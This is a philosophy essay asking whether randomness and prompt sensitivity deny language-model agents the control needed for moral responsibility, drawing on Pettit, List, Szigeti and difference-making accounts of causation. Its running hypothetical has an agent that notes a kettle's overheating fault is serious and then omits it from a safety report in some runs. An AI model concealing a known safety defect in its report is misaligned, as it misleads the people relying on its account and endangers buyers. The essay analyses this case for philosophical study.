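# Randomness, prompt sensitivity and whether an AI agent controls its choices

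## The control condition and the two doubts about language-model agents

A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model, a program trained to continue text, to plan and carry out tasks. It can search files, run code, send messages and write documents with little supervision. When such an agent does harm, people can blame the company that built it or the person who put it to work. Philosophers also ask whether the agent itself could ever be a proper target of blame. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an organisation can deserve blame over and above its members if it meets certain conditions, and List has since applied these conditions to artificial intelligence (AI). One of them is control, which requires that an agent be able to choose on the basis of its own judgments about which options are good and which are bad. Language-model agents seem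 to fail this condition, both because their outputs depend partly on random draws and because small changes in the wording of a request can change what they do.

### What "responsible" means

Pettit counts an agent as fit to be held responsible for a choice if it is a proper candidate for blame when the choice is bad and for praise when the choice is good. This is more demanding than other senses of "responsible". A dog that soils a carpet is responsible for the stain in the sense that it caused it. Parents may be responsible for what their seventeen-year-old does in the sense that they have to answer for it, and perhaps pay, although they didn't do it themselves. An agent can be a candidate for blame even if nobody blames it. A person who forgives an offender still regards the offender as a candidate for blame, since otherwise there would be nothing to forgive.

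Disputes about AI that reach a court or tribunal are mostly about who is legally responsible. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that the tribunal rejected this argument. No legal system has so far made an AI system a legal person. Such rulings determine who must pay, but not whether a machine could also be fit for blame. Similarly, a parent's duty to pay for a window their child broke does little to show whether the child is to blame.

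### Three conditions for fitness

Pettit set out his conditions in 2007 and compared them with what some Christian catechisms require for a serious sin: grave matter, full knowledge and full consent of the will. An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets all of the following.

- Value relevance: it is an autonomous agent, and in this choice it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
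- Value judgment: it has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge how good or bad the options are.
- Value sensitivity: it has the control it needs to choose between the options on the basis of those judgments.

Pettit takes each condition to be necessary and assumes that together they are enough. The question of blame does not arise for someone choosing between two identical tins of soup. Someone who could not have known that the soup was poisoned lacks the means to judge. An agent lacks value sensitivity if it sees what is at stake but cannot act accordingly.

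List and Pettit restated the conditions in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, labels them normative significance, judgmental capacity and relevant control, and illustrates them with Volkswagen's breach of emissions laws. The breach harmed other people, the company could understand that harm, and it could have complied, since nobody forced it to break the law. The 2011 version of the control condition requires the control needed for choosing between the options, but omits the 2007 phrase about choosing on the basis of value judgments. List and Pettit probably didn't mean to change the substance. For machines, though, the longer wording is safer, because a device that tossed a coin and followed the result would choose between options in a weak sense, yet nobody would say it acted on a judgment. "The control condition" therefore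 means the 2007 requirement that the agent be able to choose between options on the basis of its judgments of their value.

The control condition applies to one choice at a time. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, distinguishes the specific ability to do something now from the general ability to do it across many circumstances. A tennis player who is miles from any court cannot serve at that moment but still has the general ability to serve. An agent that lacks only the specific ability has an excuse for the act in question, while an agent that lacks the general ability is, more drastically, exempt. People stop treating an exempt agent as a participant in blame and praise and see it as something to manage. Doubts about whether language-model agents have control could concern either ability.

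Pettit assumes that individual human beings have the relevant sort of control, without analysing what it consists in, and then looks for a difference between people and groups that would explain why groups lack it. If no such difference holds up, groups have as good a claim to control as people do. The same method suits machines, and it requires anyone who doubts that they have control to say how they differ from people in a way that would explain the lack.

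Some philosophers deny that blame depends on control. Piovarchy imagines a company, ACME, whose founders designed its decision procedure so that it cannot take environmental harm into account. ACME then pollutes a village's groundwater. It could not have decided otherwise, yet the villagers' blame seems apt, even once they understand how the company works. Piovarchy concludes that an agent deserves blame when its action expresses an objectionable evaluation, whether or not it could have avoided the wrong. Piovarchy concedes that not every reader will share the intuition, and a defender of the control condition can redirect the blame to the founders. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that the requirement's exact form is open to argument but maintains that some requirement of freedom and control must stand.

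### From companies to machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that conditions written for companies can also apply to software. He starts from cases in which the blame that individuals deserve does not add up to what the harm seems to call for. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 and almost two hundred people died, an inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a fitting degree. An AI system could leave a similar gap if it did harm even though its developers, owners and operators had all taken proper care. List is clear that a gap does not by itself prove that the system is responsible, because a hurricane leaves one too and is not to blame. The system must also meet the conditions, and List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent this. He even treats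 companies as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of circuits. Where a system does not meet the conditions, he would consider making its owners or operators strictly liable, which means that they pay for the harm even if they were not at fault. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) reject this approach in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, arguing that companies and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. List himself grants that human beings make up a company but only design and operate an AI system, a difference that will come up again later.

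Value relevance and value judgment are both much disputed when the agent is a machine. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts the literature into accommodating views, on which a sufficiently complex functional organisation could support moral agency, and sceptical views, on which current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela is at the accommodating end. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, his study of two language-model agents concludes that generative AI already has goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over its actions. Most of this dispute can be left aside, because even if an agent faced a choice that mattered and could judge the options well, randomness and sensitivity to wording would still threaten its control.

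### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its weights are numbers adjusted during training that stay the same while the model is in use. Together, the weights and a given text determine how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. A procedure called decoding then picks one token, often by a random draw, and adds it to the text. The model then computes probabilities for the following token.

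The prompt is the text the model receives. In an agent, it contains far more than the user's request. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) includes in the prompt the system's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents, descriptions of the available tools and the results of tools the agent has already used.

Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent as a loop built around the model. In each round, the surrounding software assembles a prompt and the model generates text. The software parses that text, reading it according to fixed rules and converting it into an action, such as a database query, a file edit or a refund. Using outside software in this way is known as a tool call. The software adds the tool's result to the record, and the next round begins. The agent's actions therefore depend on generated text that another program reads as a command, so a small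 difference in wording can have large effects. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message on several occasions. It may ask a clarifying question on one run, check the account first on another, and recommend that a human take over on a third.

The term "persona" concerns who or what is supposed to be choosing. A model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but developers train it further so that it usually answers as one character, the persona. This is most often a helpful assistant with fairly stable traits and aims. A user who complains that the assistant hid something is complaining about the persona, and how the persona relates to the model weights that produce it is an open question.

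### The safety report

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent draft the product-safety report for a new electric kettle. The agent opens the test records and finds that the base overheated after long use in several tests. It writes in its working notes that the fault is serious and that buyers should know about it. It can disclose the defect in the report or leave it out before filing the report with a tool call.

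Suppose an engineer runs the task 100 times with the same prompt. The agent records the same judgment in its notes each time, but it discloses the defect in 90 runs and omits it in 10. The engineer then changes "write the safety report for the new kettle" to "put together the safety write-up for the new kettle" and runs the task another 100 times. Now the agent omits the defect in 25 runs. In practice the notes would vary too, but the example holds the judgment fixed to focus on what happens between the judgment and the act.

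Each of the engineer's two findings supports an argument against the agent's fitness to be held responsible. The argument from chance runs as follows.

- C1. An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice only if it can choose between the options on the basis of its judgments of their value.
- C2. With the prompt unchanged, random draws of tokens settle whether the agent discloses the defect or omits it.
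- C3. If random draws settle which option an agent takes, the agent cannot choose on the basis of its value judgments.
- C4. So the agent is not fit to be held responsible for disclosing or omitting the defect.

C3 is the premise to test. C2 describes the machinery, and an account of decoding can confirm it or make it more exact.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, comes closest to a published version of this argument. He writes that random draws may look like a choice among alternatives, but "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". This claim is weaker than C3. It denies that randomness could give a model control, whereas C3 implies that randomness takes control away from an agent that would otherwise have it. Keshet doesn't need the stronger claim, because his case is that models lack intrinsic intentionality (thoughts that mean something to the system itself)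 and the capacity to own an action. He would reach the same verdict about a model that always took its most probable token. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is far more open to free will in machines, but he also advises against looking for it in indeterministic algorithms. Keshet and List can therefore agree that a random draw adds nothing to an agent's freedom, but their agreement doesn't settle C3.

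The argument from prompt sensitivity begins from the same requirement.

- P1. An agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice only if it can choose between the options on the basis of its judgments of their value.
- P2. A change in the wording of the request, which makes neither option better or worse, changes how often the agent omits the defect.
- P3. If a change that makes neither option better or worse alters what an agent does, the agent cannot choose on the basis of its value judgments.
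- P4. So the agent is not fit to be held responsible for disclosing or omitting the defect.

Here P3 is the premise to test, and P2 is a matter for experiment. There is already evidence of something like P2 in moral verdicts, though not yet in actions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models, all since superseded, several versions of everyday moral dilemmas that kept the underlying conflict the same, and collected 129,156 judgments. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict withstood superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. That is a large share, but something relevant may have changed, because a new narrator can alter what a reader infers about the people involved, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out. The kettle example avoids that complication by changing only a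 few neutral words.

The two arguments are independent. If the engineer sets the decoder to take the most probable token every time, C2 no longer holds in a perfectly controlled run, but a reworded prompt can still make the agent omit the defect instead of disclosing it. Conversely, an agent that no rewording could affect might still omit the defect in one run out of ten. A philosopher who follows Piovarchy would reject the first premise of both arguments, since on that view fitness for blame does not depend on control.

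For anyone who accepts the control condition, C3 and P3 resemble an older worry about companies. Individual members do everything that a company does, and they do it intentionally, so the members seem to have all the control and the company none. In both cases, something other than the agent's own judgment appears to settle the act. For a company it is the members, and for a language-model agent it is the random draw or the wording of the prompt. Pettit thought he could answer the worry about companies with the idea of program explanation, on which a company can control an outcome by making it nearly certain that some member or other will bring it about.

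## Program explanation: how a group can control what its members do

Suppose the kettle manufacturer's own staff, rather than an AI agent, had written the safety report. The management committee votes to leave out the overheating. The product manager, who knows the test results, writes the report to match and files it. Most people would say the company concealed a defect. Yet the product manager typed every word and could have refused, and the committee's vote was just a few people raising their hands. One might conclude that these people controlled what happened and that "the company" is only a name for them.

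### The argument against group control

Pettit had to refute this argument in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), the paper that contains his three conditions. The steps of the argument are as follows.

- G1. Individual members do whatever a group does.
- G2. Those members control what they do, including what they do on the group's behalf.
- G3. One and the same action cannot be under the reason-sensitive control of both a group and a member.
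- G4. So the group does not control what it does.

The control condition requires reason-sensitive control, so a group that lacked it would not be fit to be held responsible for anything.

Hardly anyone disputes G1. In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, Szigeti rejects Pettit's conclusions but reports that both sides accept it as a premise. The problem is harder for companies than for human bodies because a company's members act intentionally, whereas a body's cells also do all the work but have no intentions.

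Pettit could have avoided the problem by giving up G2 and treating employees as cogs. That would have had a serious drawback, because the product manager would then not be to blame for a report she knew to be misleading. People who want to blame companies usually want to add to the blame that individuals deserve. As Szigeti remarks, they don't hope to hold companies responsible by excusing individuals.

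That leaves G3, which looks plausible when the group and a member disagree. Suppose the company's judgment favours concealing the defect and the product manager's favours disclosing it. The report can't do both, so it seems that it can follow only one of their judgments.

Pettit himself points out that when a group gives an instruction, one or more of its members give it. A defender of group control therefore can't rely on the reply that the company told the product manager what to write, because G1 applies to that instruction exactly as it applied to the report. Whoever drafted the instruction controlled the drafting, and the committee members controlled their votes. The people who set up the committee were individuals too. If the company has control, it cannot be because it performed some earlier action that no member performed.

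### The boiling flask

Pettit's solution relies on a general theory of explanation that he and the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1990 in *Program Explanation*. Their standard example is a closed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. At some moment a molecule, or a small cluster of molecules, hits the glass hard enough to break a bond, and the crack spreads from there. That impact is the implementing cause. But someone who wants to know why the flask cracked learns more from "the water was boiling" than from the history of one molecule, because if this molecule had not cracked the glass, another one in the boiling water would have.

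The puzzle is how the boiling can explain the crack. The temperature of the water depends entirely on how its molecules are moving, and the molecular impacts are enough to crack the flask on their own. According to what philosophers call the exclusion principle, if a lower-level property is enough to produce an effect, then normally no higher-level property that depends on it also produces that effect. Jackson and Pettit accept this principle and conclude that the boiling produces nothing, but they argue that it is still causally relevant, even though it is not causally efficacious. It "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that a certain result appears on the screen although electrical processes physically produce it.

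Three conditions must hold for a higher-level fact to program for an effect.

- The higher-level fact can be realised in many ways. Water can boil with its molecules in countless different arrangements of position and speed.
- Almost every one of these arrangements includes something sufficient for the effect, here a molecule or cluster that will hit the glass hard enough.
- The arrangement that actually occurs includes such a cause.

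The first condition excludes explanations that only restate the molecular cause. If boiling water could have only one molecular arrangement, citing the boiling would be an indirect way of citing that arrangement, and would add no information about what else might have cracked the glass. The second condition excludes flukes. A freak collision might crack a flask of lukewarm water, but being lukewarm would not explain the crack, since almost no arrangement of lukewarm water contains a collision like that. The third condition requires the explanation to match what actually happened. If someone smashes the flask with a hammer before any molecule has hit hard enough to crack it, the water didn't crack the glass, though it may well have been about to.

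The second condition includes the word "almost" because Pettit says that the higher-level fact "more or less" ensures the effect. He needs the qualification because even boiling water could in principle settle into an arrangement in which no molecule hits the glass hard enough. Programming therefore comes in degrees, and Pettit sets no threshold below which a fact only makes an effect likely and no longer programs for it.

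### Performers and backups

A group has a constitution, meaning the written rules and settled practices by which it forms judgments and assigns tasks. At the kettle company, the constitution makes the product manager responsible for filing safety reports that follow the committee's decisions. If she is ill, resigns or refuses, the task passes to her deputy, and then to the head of the legal department. Once the committee has voted, some member will very probably file a report that leaves out the overheating.

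The three conditions also hold for the company. Many combinations of people and actions could realise its commitment to concealing the defect, and nearly all of them include somebody who files the misleading report. Here the product manager files it, and her action is the implementing cause. Staff can leave and be replaced without disturbing this pattern, just as the water keeps boiling while individual molecules speed up and slow down.

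Suppose that each person whose turn comes would file the report with probability 0.9, regardless of why the task reached them. With no backups, the company gets its report 90% of the time. One backup raises this to 99%, and two raise it to 99.9%. In general, if each of n people would do the task with probability p, the chance that somebody does it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula assumes that refusals are independent, and for a serious wrong they often won't be. If the product manager refuses because the kettle could burn people, her deputy and the head of legal may refuse for the same reason. Backups then add much less than the formula suggests. A company can therefore have firm control over whether its invoices go out but much weaker control over whether its staff will help it do something terrible.

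Pettit can now reject G3. The company controls whether somebody files a misleading report, while the product manager controls whether she is the one who files it. If she judges that she should refuse and the company judges that the report should be filed, both judgments can take effect, because the deputy can file it instead. G3 seemed plausible because the example left out the deputy. The same distinction answers the familiar excuse that somebody else would have filed the report had she refused. That may well be true, but it is a fact about the company's control and doesn't reduce hers.

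Pettit sees no double counting in blaming both the company and the member. The company is responsible for arranging matters so that someone would do the deed, and the member is responsible for doing it. *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* describes these as two separate domains of control. Pettit also loosens the relation between them there, writing that a corporation "allows or programs for" an employee's failure insofar as its procedures make the failure possible or probable. Making a failure possible is much weaker than more or less ensuring it, so the flask is a poor model for negligence. The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, for example, sank after sailing with its bow doors open. Slack procedures made that possible, but they did not make it nearly certain on any given crossing.

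Pettit argues differently about negligence. A company might plead that it cannot make sure its employees live up to its judgments because it lacks the means to monitor them. He replies that such a company can nearly always set up the means, and that an agent that can give itself a capacity already has it in the sense that matters. The company may need time, which could excuse a first or second failure, but it has no excuse over the longer run. This reply is sensible, but it presupposes that the company controls whether it sets up the monitoring. Members would have to set it up, so the reply works only if the argument from programming has already succeeded.

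### Whose reasons?

Programming alone does not amount to control. Boiling water programs for the crack in the flask, but the water does not control anything. The group must also program for what it does in a reason-sensitive way. Pettit takes human control for granted and argues that, whatever it consists in, programming lets a group share in it. He later comes closer to explaining human control when he describes it as a disposition, built up under natural and cultural pressures, to respond reliably to the considerations that bear on a choice. This is still only a sketch, because it leaves open how reliable the response must be and over what range of situations.

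Pettit also explains how the reasons can belong to the group. By his account, if one dictator decided everything, the company would have no mind apart from the dictator's, and the control would be the dictator's too. He uses a problem he calls the discursive dilemma to argue that when members vote, the group's judgments can be more than a tally of what they think. At the kettle company, for example, three managers might agree that the company should recall the kettle if, and only if, the fault is dangerous and the company can afford a recall. They then vote on all three matters.

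| | Is the fault dangerous? | Can the company afford a recall? | Should it recall the kettle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The three majority verdicts are inconsistent, even though each manager's own votes are consistent. Nobody could do business for long with a company that announced all three, so the managers need a way to notice and repair the conflict. They might check each vote against the earlier ones and look for a compromise when the verdicts clash, a method Pettit calls the straw-vote procedure. If they decide to stand by the first two verdicts, the staff will recall the kettle because the company has judged that it should, even though two of the three managers disagree with that judgment.

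The example lets Pettit attribute a judgment to the company. A critic can accept this and still deny that the company controls what its staff do in response to that judgment.

### A program and a crime profile

Szigeti argues that even if program explanation works for flasks, it cannot make a group responsible. In his sense, an agent has control over an outcome when it is up to the agent whether the outcome occurs, so that the course of events runs through the agent. A program that produces nothing does not contribute to the course of events. It carries information about what would have happened otherwise, such as that another manager would have signed if this one had not. Szigeti thinks such information may help explain a deed but has no bearing on who is to blame for it.

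Szigeti compares a group's program with a statistical crime profile. Suppose that people with a certain psychological and social background are very likely to commit a certain crime. The profile then programs for the crime in the same sense as the boiling programs for the crack. If one person who fits it doesn't commit the crime, another very probably will. Some people have argued that this likelihood could justify measures against those who fit the profile, which Szigeti considers highly contentious. Whether or not they are right, it would make no sense to blame the profile itself, because it is an abstract statistic. Someone who blamed it would be misunderstanding what sort of thing it is, rather than being harsh or unfair. The comparison uses Jackson and Pettit's own description, since they call the boiling of the water an abstract statistic.

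Defenders can reply that the group wrote its program when it adopted a policy or passed a rule, whereas nobody wrote the crime profile. Szigeti answers, first, that members did the writing, as Pettit concedes about every instruction a group gives, so defenders must still show that the group controlled those acts of writing. Second, he thinks it does not matter who put the program in place. Defenders must explain how the group, as a group, gets particular people to carry the program out, and a program without causal power cannot explain that. Szigeti also regards it as circular to reply that the group is an agent and the profile is not, because on the defenders' own view a group must have control before it counts as an agent.

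Szigeti thinks backups don't help either. Unlike a molecule hitting the glass, the deputy can choose whether to file the report. If the product manager refuses and the deputy steps in, that is the deputy's own choice, and the program no more made the deputy choose than it made the product manager refuse. Szigeti contrasts this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, in which a hidden mechanism will force a person to make a certain choice if they are about to make a different one. Such a mechanism would guarantee the result, whereas the group's program can only be followed by one free choice after another. Szigeti is therefore suspicious when Pettit and others say the program "ensures" the deed, since ensuring is something that causes do. If the program isn't a cause, as they claim, it lets us predict that someone will act but doesn't help bring this about.

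### Does the constitution do more than predict?

Some of this misses Pettit's position. He blames the company, not the program. The company has the program in roughly the way that a person has a policy of never lending money, and blaming a person for following a policy is not a category mistake, though blaming the policy itself would be. Szigeti can still restate the objection without the category mistake by arguing that if a company is related to its members' acts only as a statistic is related to the cases it covers, the company has done nothing to deserve blame.

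Pettit's best reply is to ask what would have happened if the group had judged differently. If the committee reverses its vote on Monday, the staff will still have the same characters and the same worries about their jobs. But on Tuesday the product manager will file a report that discloses the overheating, and if she is away, her deputy will file it instead. Because the company's judgment changed, its constitution has led the manager and her possible replacements to do the opposite of what they would have done before. The crime profile contains no judgment that could change, and the people who fit it do not consult it to find out what to do, so rewriting it would correct a description without changing the crimes.

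The two cases also differ in what happens after a failure. If the company has decided that it must disclose the defect and the first draft leaves it out, a reviewer can send the draft back because it departs from that decision. Pettit expects corporations to do this kind of monitoring and policing. When fewer people commit the crime than a statistical profile predicts, the statistician changes the profile rather than correcting the people.

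This reply starts from a pattern that anyone could check by comparing what a company's staff do under one decision with what they do under another. A company whose staff ignored its decisions would fail this test, regardless of what is written in its constitution. Because the reply doesn't infer that the company has control from the claim that it is an agent, it avoids the circular answer that Szigeti rules out.

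The free choices of the backups fit this reply. A hospital draws up a rota for the night shift and keeps a list of doctors to call if someone drops out. Every doctor who comes in chooses to, but the rota is still the reason the ward always has a doctor. Without it, the ward would have no doctor on some nights. People can follow an arrangement freely and still act because of it. Szigeti asks how the group gets a particular individual to act, but Pettit's claim is that the group controls whether anyone acts, not which individual does.

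The regress objection is that every decision of the company leads back to individuals who voted for it. Each manager controlled their own vote, but none of them controlled how the votes combined, or that the procedure would make the company stand by two verdicts and override the third. When the company recalls the kettle against the wishes of two managers out of three, the decision depends on both their votes and the rules for handling a conflict. Individuals also made those rules, perhaps long ago, but nobody chooses the whole of their own upbringing either, and people don't usually lose control of their actions because of that. The comparison is weaker for a company whose founders are still in charge and can change the rules at will, and Szigeti has a better case there for saying that the control is really the founders'.

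Pettit can also argue from a comparison with individual people. Jackson and Pettit meant their theory to cover ordinary psychological explanation, so on their view a person's decision to raise an arm programs for the movement, while events in the nervous system produce it. If a program cannot control anything because it produces nothing, people don't control their arms. Szigeti does not discuss the general theory, so he does not answer this argument directly. The difference he stresses is real, since a deputy, unlike a nerve cell, can refuse on grounds of conscience. That power makes a group's program less dependable in some cases, but it doesn't show that programs in general cannot control anything.

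Many readers will draw another lesson from the comparison, because they are surer that decisions cause actions than of any theory on which decisions only program for them. The reply about Monday's vote supports the same lesson. On that reply, the staff's conduct depends on the company's judgment, so a different judgment would have led to a different report. Many philosophers would call that dependence causal. Pettit can reserve "cause" for the events that physically produce an effect, such as molecular impacts and keystrokes, but then his answer to the crime profile rests on a dependence that looks causal in all but name. His reply therefore meets the charge that a constitution only predicts, but it does not support the further claim that a group can control its members' actions without its judgments being among the causes.

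Dropping that claim would satisfy Szigeti's main demand, since he allows that a group with causal control could be responsible if it met the other conditions. But he also argues that once the group's judgment counts as a cause of the deed, in the sense of making the difference to whether it happens, the members' own contributions no longer count as causes. The product manager would then lose the control that Pettit deliberately left her.

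## Difference-making: a causal account of higher-level control

Whether the product manager would lose her control depends on what counts as a cause. Jackson and Pettit accepted the exclusion principle, so they had to deny that a company's judgment or a person's intention produces anything. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the principle and hold that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. By that standard, a person's intention is often the cause of an action when the exact firing of the neurons behind it is not.

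### Two counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were the case. On List and Menzies's account, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two counterfactuals are true.

- The positive counterfactual: if F were present, G would be present (F □→ G).
- The negative counterfactual: if F were absent, G would be absent (¬F □→ ¬G).

A □→ B means "if A were true, B would be true", and ¬A means "A is not true". The counterfactual A □→ B is true if, among the possible situations in which A holds, B holds in all those most like the actual one.

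List's own example is raising an arm to vote. Suppose Manager B, who voted to recall the kettle, did so by a show of hands. F is B's intention to vote yes, and G is B's hand going up. The positive counterfactual keeps the intention and varies small things, such as the chair speaking a little louder or B sitting one seat further along. B's hand still goes up. The negative counterfactual removes the intention and leaves the rest alone, so that B is undecided or means to vote no. B's hand then stays down. Both counterfactuals are true, so the intention is a difference-making cause of the vote. The negative counterfactual would be false if a muscle spasm had been about to lift B's arm anyway, and the positive one would be false if B's arm were liable to seize up.

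On David Lewis's standard theory of counterfactuals, the positive counterfactual would be true automatically whenever B had the intention and raised a hand, because no other situation is as similar to the actual one as it is to itself. List and Menzies drop this assumption and treat situations that differ only in unimportant ways as equally close, so a single lucky match between intention and act doesn't make the counterfactual true. They let context, and sometimes the rules of a particular science, determine which differences are unimportant. That is reasonable, but two people could then apply the same test to the same agent and disagree because they had different circumstances in mind.

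### Why the exact brain state fails the test

When B votes, B's brain is in some exact state N, with particular neurons firing in a particular order. N realises the intention and is enough to make the hand go up, so the positive counterfactual is true of N as well. But in the most similar situations without N, a few neurons fire slightly later, B still intends to vote yes, and the hand still goes up. The negative counterfactual is therefore false of N, so N is sufficient for the vote but is not a difference-making cause of it.

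The same thing can happen with a drug. In List and Menzies's example, the possible doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and only doses of 150 mg or more cure the illness. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers.

| Candidate cause of the recovery | Positive counterfactual | Negative counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| A dose above 50 mg | False, since 100 mg would not cure | True |
| A dose of at least 150 mg | True | True |
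| A dose of exactly 150 mg | True | False, since 200 mg would also cure |

Philosophers call a cause "proportional" to its effect if it is neither too broad, like "above 50 mg", nor too specific, like "exactly 150 mg". The exact brain state is too specific in the same way.

This argument works only if many different brain states can realise the same intention. List and Menzies borrow an example from Woodward's *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008). Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average rate, so the monkey's intention doesn't depend on any one sequence.

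On List and Menzies's account, the difference-making cause can be the higher-level state, its realiser, or both. If a monkey made a certain movement only when its neurons fired in one exact pattern, that pattern would be the difference-making cause, and the general intention to reach would not be. They call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if the effect would still occur after small changes in how the higher-level state is realised. The higher-level state is then a difference-making cause and its realiser is not, which reverses the usual exclusion argument, where the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. They call the relation realisation-sensitive if such changes would remove the effect, and then both can be causes. Which of these holds for a given system is an empirical question.

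List and Menzies attack the exclusion principle as the philosopher Jaegwon Kim states it. Kim thinks of causing as producing, and a brain state can produce a movement even if another brain state would have produced it otherwise. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect, it is too weak. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, yet it makes no difference. This shows that sufficiency is not causation, but Kim could still treat production as a basic notion. Production matters less for control, where the question is whether an outcome depends on what the agent thinks.

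### Control variables

Most choices have more than two options, and a yes-or-no test describes them poorly. List therefore adds the idea of a control variable, something whose changes lead to systematic changes in something else. The volume knob on a radio is a control variable for loudness. The philosopher John Campbell, whom List quotes, argues that psychological states are control variables for human actions and that there are none at the physical level, even though psychological states depend on physical ones. If B's intention shifts from "yes" to "abstain", B's vote shifts with it. A colleague can cause this shift by telling B something new about the company's finances, but nobody could cause it by nudging a neuron at random.

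The monkey case makes Campbell's claim about the physical level look too strong. An average firing rate is a physical quantity, and Andersen aimed to let paralysed people operate devices through such signals. The exact microscopic state is not a control variable, but a coarser physical quantity may be one if it varies with the intention.

### List's test for AI systems

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List builds difference-making into a definition of free will with three conditions.

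- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and other intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List wants a definition that fits the distinctions judges draw, for example between a planned crime and harm done while sleepwalking. To apply it, he draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating something as an agent if doing so explains and predicts its behaviour well. List asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as meeting all three conditions. He allows that the explanation may be only evidence of a real capacity, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

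For intentional agency, he takes seriously the objection that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts and so have no stable beliefs. He replies that this is largely an empirical matter, and cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found internal representations of space and time that held up when the prompts varied. For alternative possibilities, he points out that any explanation in terms of choice assumes there were options. A political scientist who explains a vote assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, compared them and picked one. (His argument that even deterministic software can have such options is covered later, in the discussion of chance.) For causal control, the question is whether the control variables for a system's actions always lie in its low-level algorithm or sometimes lie in what it represents and aims at.

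A chess computer would seem to pass the difference-making test too easily, since it plays the legal move it scores highest and would have played another if it had scored that one higher. List avoids this result by requiring that an explanation in terms of choice be better than any explanation without it. We can explain a chess computer's moves equally well by treating it as a device with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, and a thermostat can be explained in the same way. For people, and perhaps for a sufficiently complex AI system, no such description is feasible in practice.

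The test depends heavily on this restriction, which is also its least secure part. What is feasible depends on the investigators as well as on the system. If engineers found a simple way to predict a language model from its weights, the model would lose its claim to free will without having changed. List can reply that only the evidence for the capacity would be lost, and that the model might still have the capacity itself. But then he needs another explanation of what the chess computer lacks. The restriction is best read as a warning against crediting simple devices with minds, and difference-making as the part of the test that bears directly on control.

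When applying the control condition, it also matters which state we vary in the counterfactuals. List's clause covers intentional states in general, whereas Pettit's condition concerns choosing on the basis of value judgments, so the judgment has to make the difference. Consider a smoker who judges that lighting another cigarette would be wrong and lights it anyway. The intention to light it makes a difference, because the smoker would not have lit it otherwise, but the value judgment does not. List does not claim that free will is enough for responsibility, which he thinks also requires the capacity for moral thought.

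### Does the company's control cost the members theirs?

On this account, a company committee's decision can count as a cause of the misleading report, as the reply about Monday's vote suggested. Szigeti thinks the members then lack control themselves, because they are replaceable. Many different crowds could have stormed the Bastille, so on the difference-making account the mob, rather than the particular people in it, brought it down. Similarly, a central bank's decision on interest rates changes inflation, whoever makes up the bank. If control requires being a cause, the members of such groups have no control over the result, and responsibility moves from them to the group.

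The alternative is that the group and its members both pass the test. Szigeti argues that the same counterfactuals then hold at both levels, and the group's causal role reduces to that of its members. The company could not be blamed for anything beyond what its staff did.

Part of this problem would arise even without groups. Suppose one gunman shoots and kills a man while a second stands ready to fire if the first doesn't. The negative counterfactual, that the man would have survived if the first gunman had not fired, is false, even though the first gunman's shot killed him. List and Menzies explicitly set such cases aside. The product manager whose deputy is ready to act in her place is in the same position as the first gunman.

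Votes raise a similar problem. If the committee decided to conceal the defect by three votes to two, each of the three votes made the difference, but if it decided by four to one, no single vote did. It would be odd if members who vote for a wrong escaped blame because one more member voted with them. So a causal contribution can matter for blame without satisfying the negative counterfactual.

In *Against proportionality*, Shapiro and Sober (2012) reject such a condition in general. They imagine a quantity Y that depends on a quantity X, where X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. If X is in fact 3, it seems wrong to call "X = 3 caused Y = 6" false merely because X = 22 would have given the same result. In their view, causal claims involve a contrast. A dose of 150 mg rather than 100 mg caused the patient's recovery, but 150 mg rather than 200 mg did not. The contrast also matters for the product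 manager. If she had refused to file the misleading report, her deputy would have filed it, but if she had quietly filed an honest one, buyers would have learned of the fault unless a colleague caught the report first.

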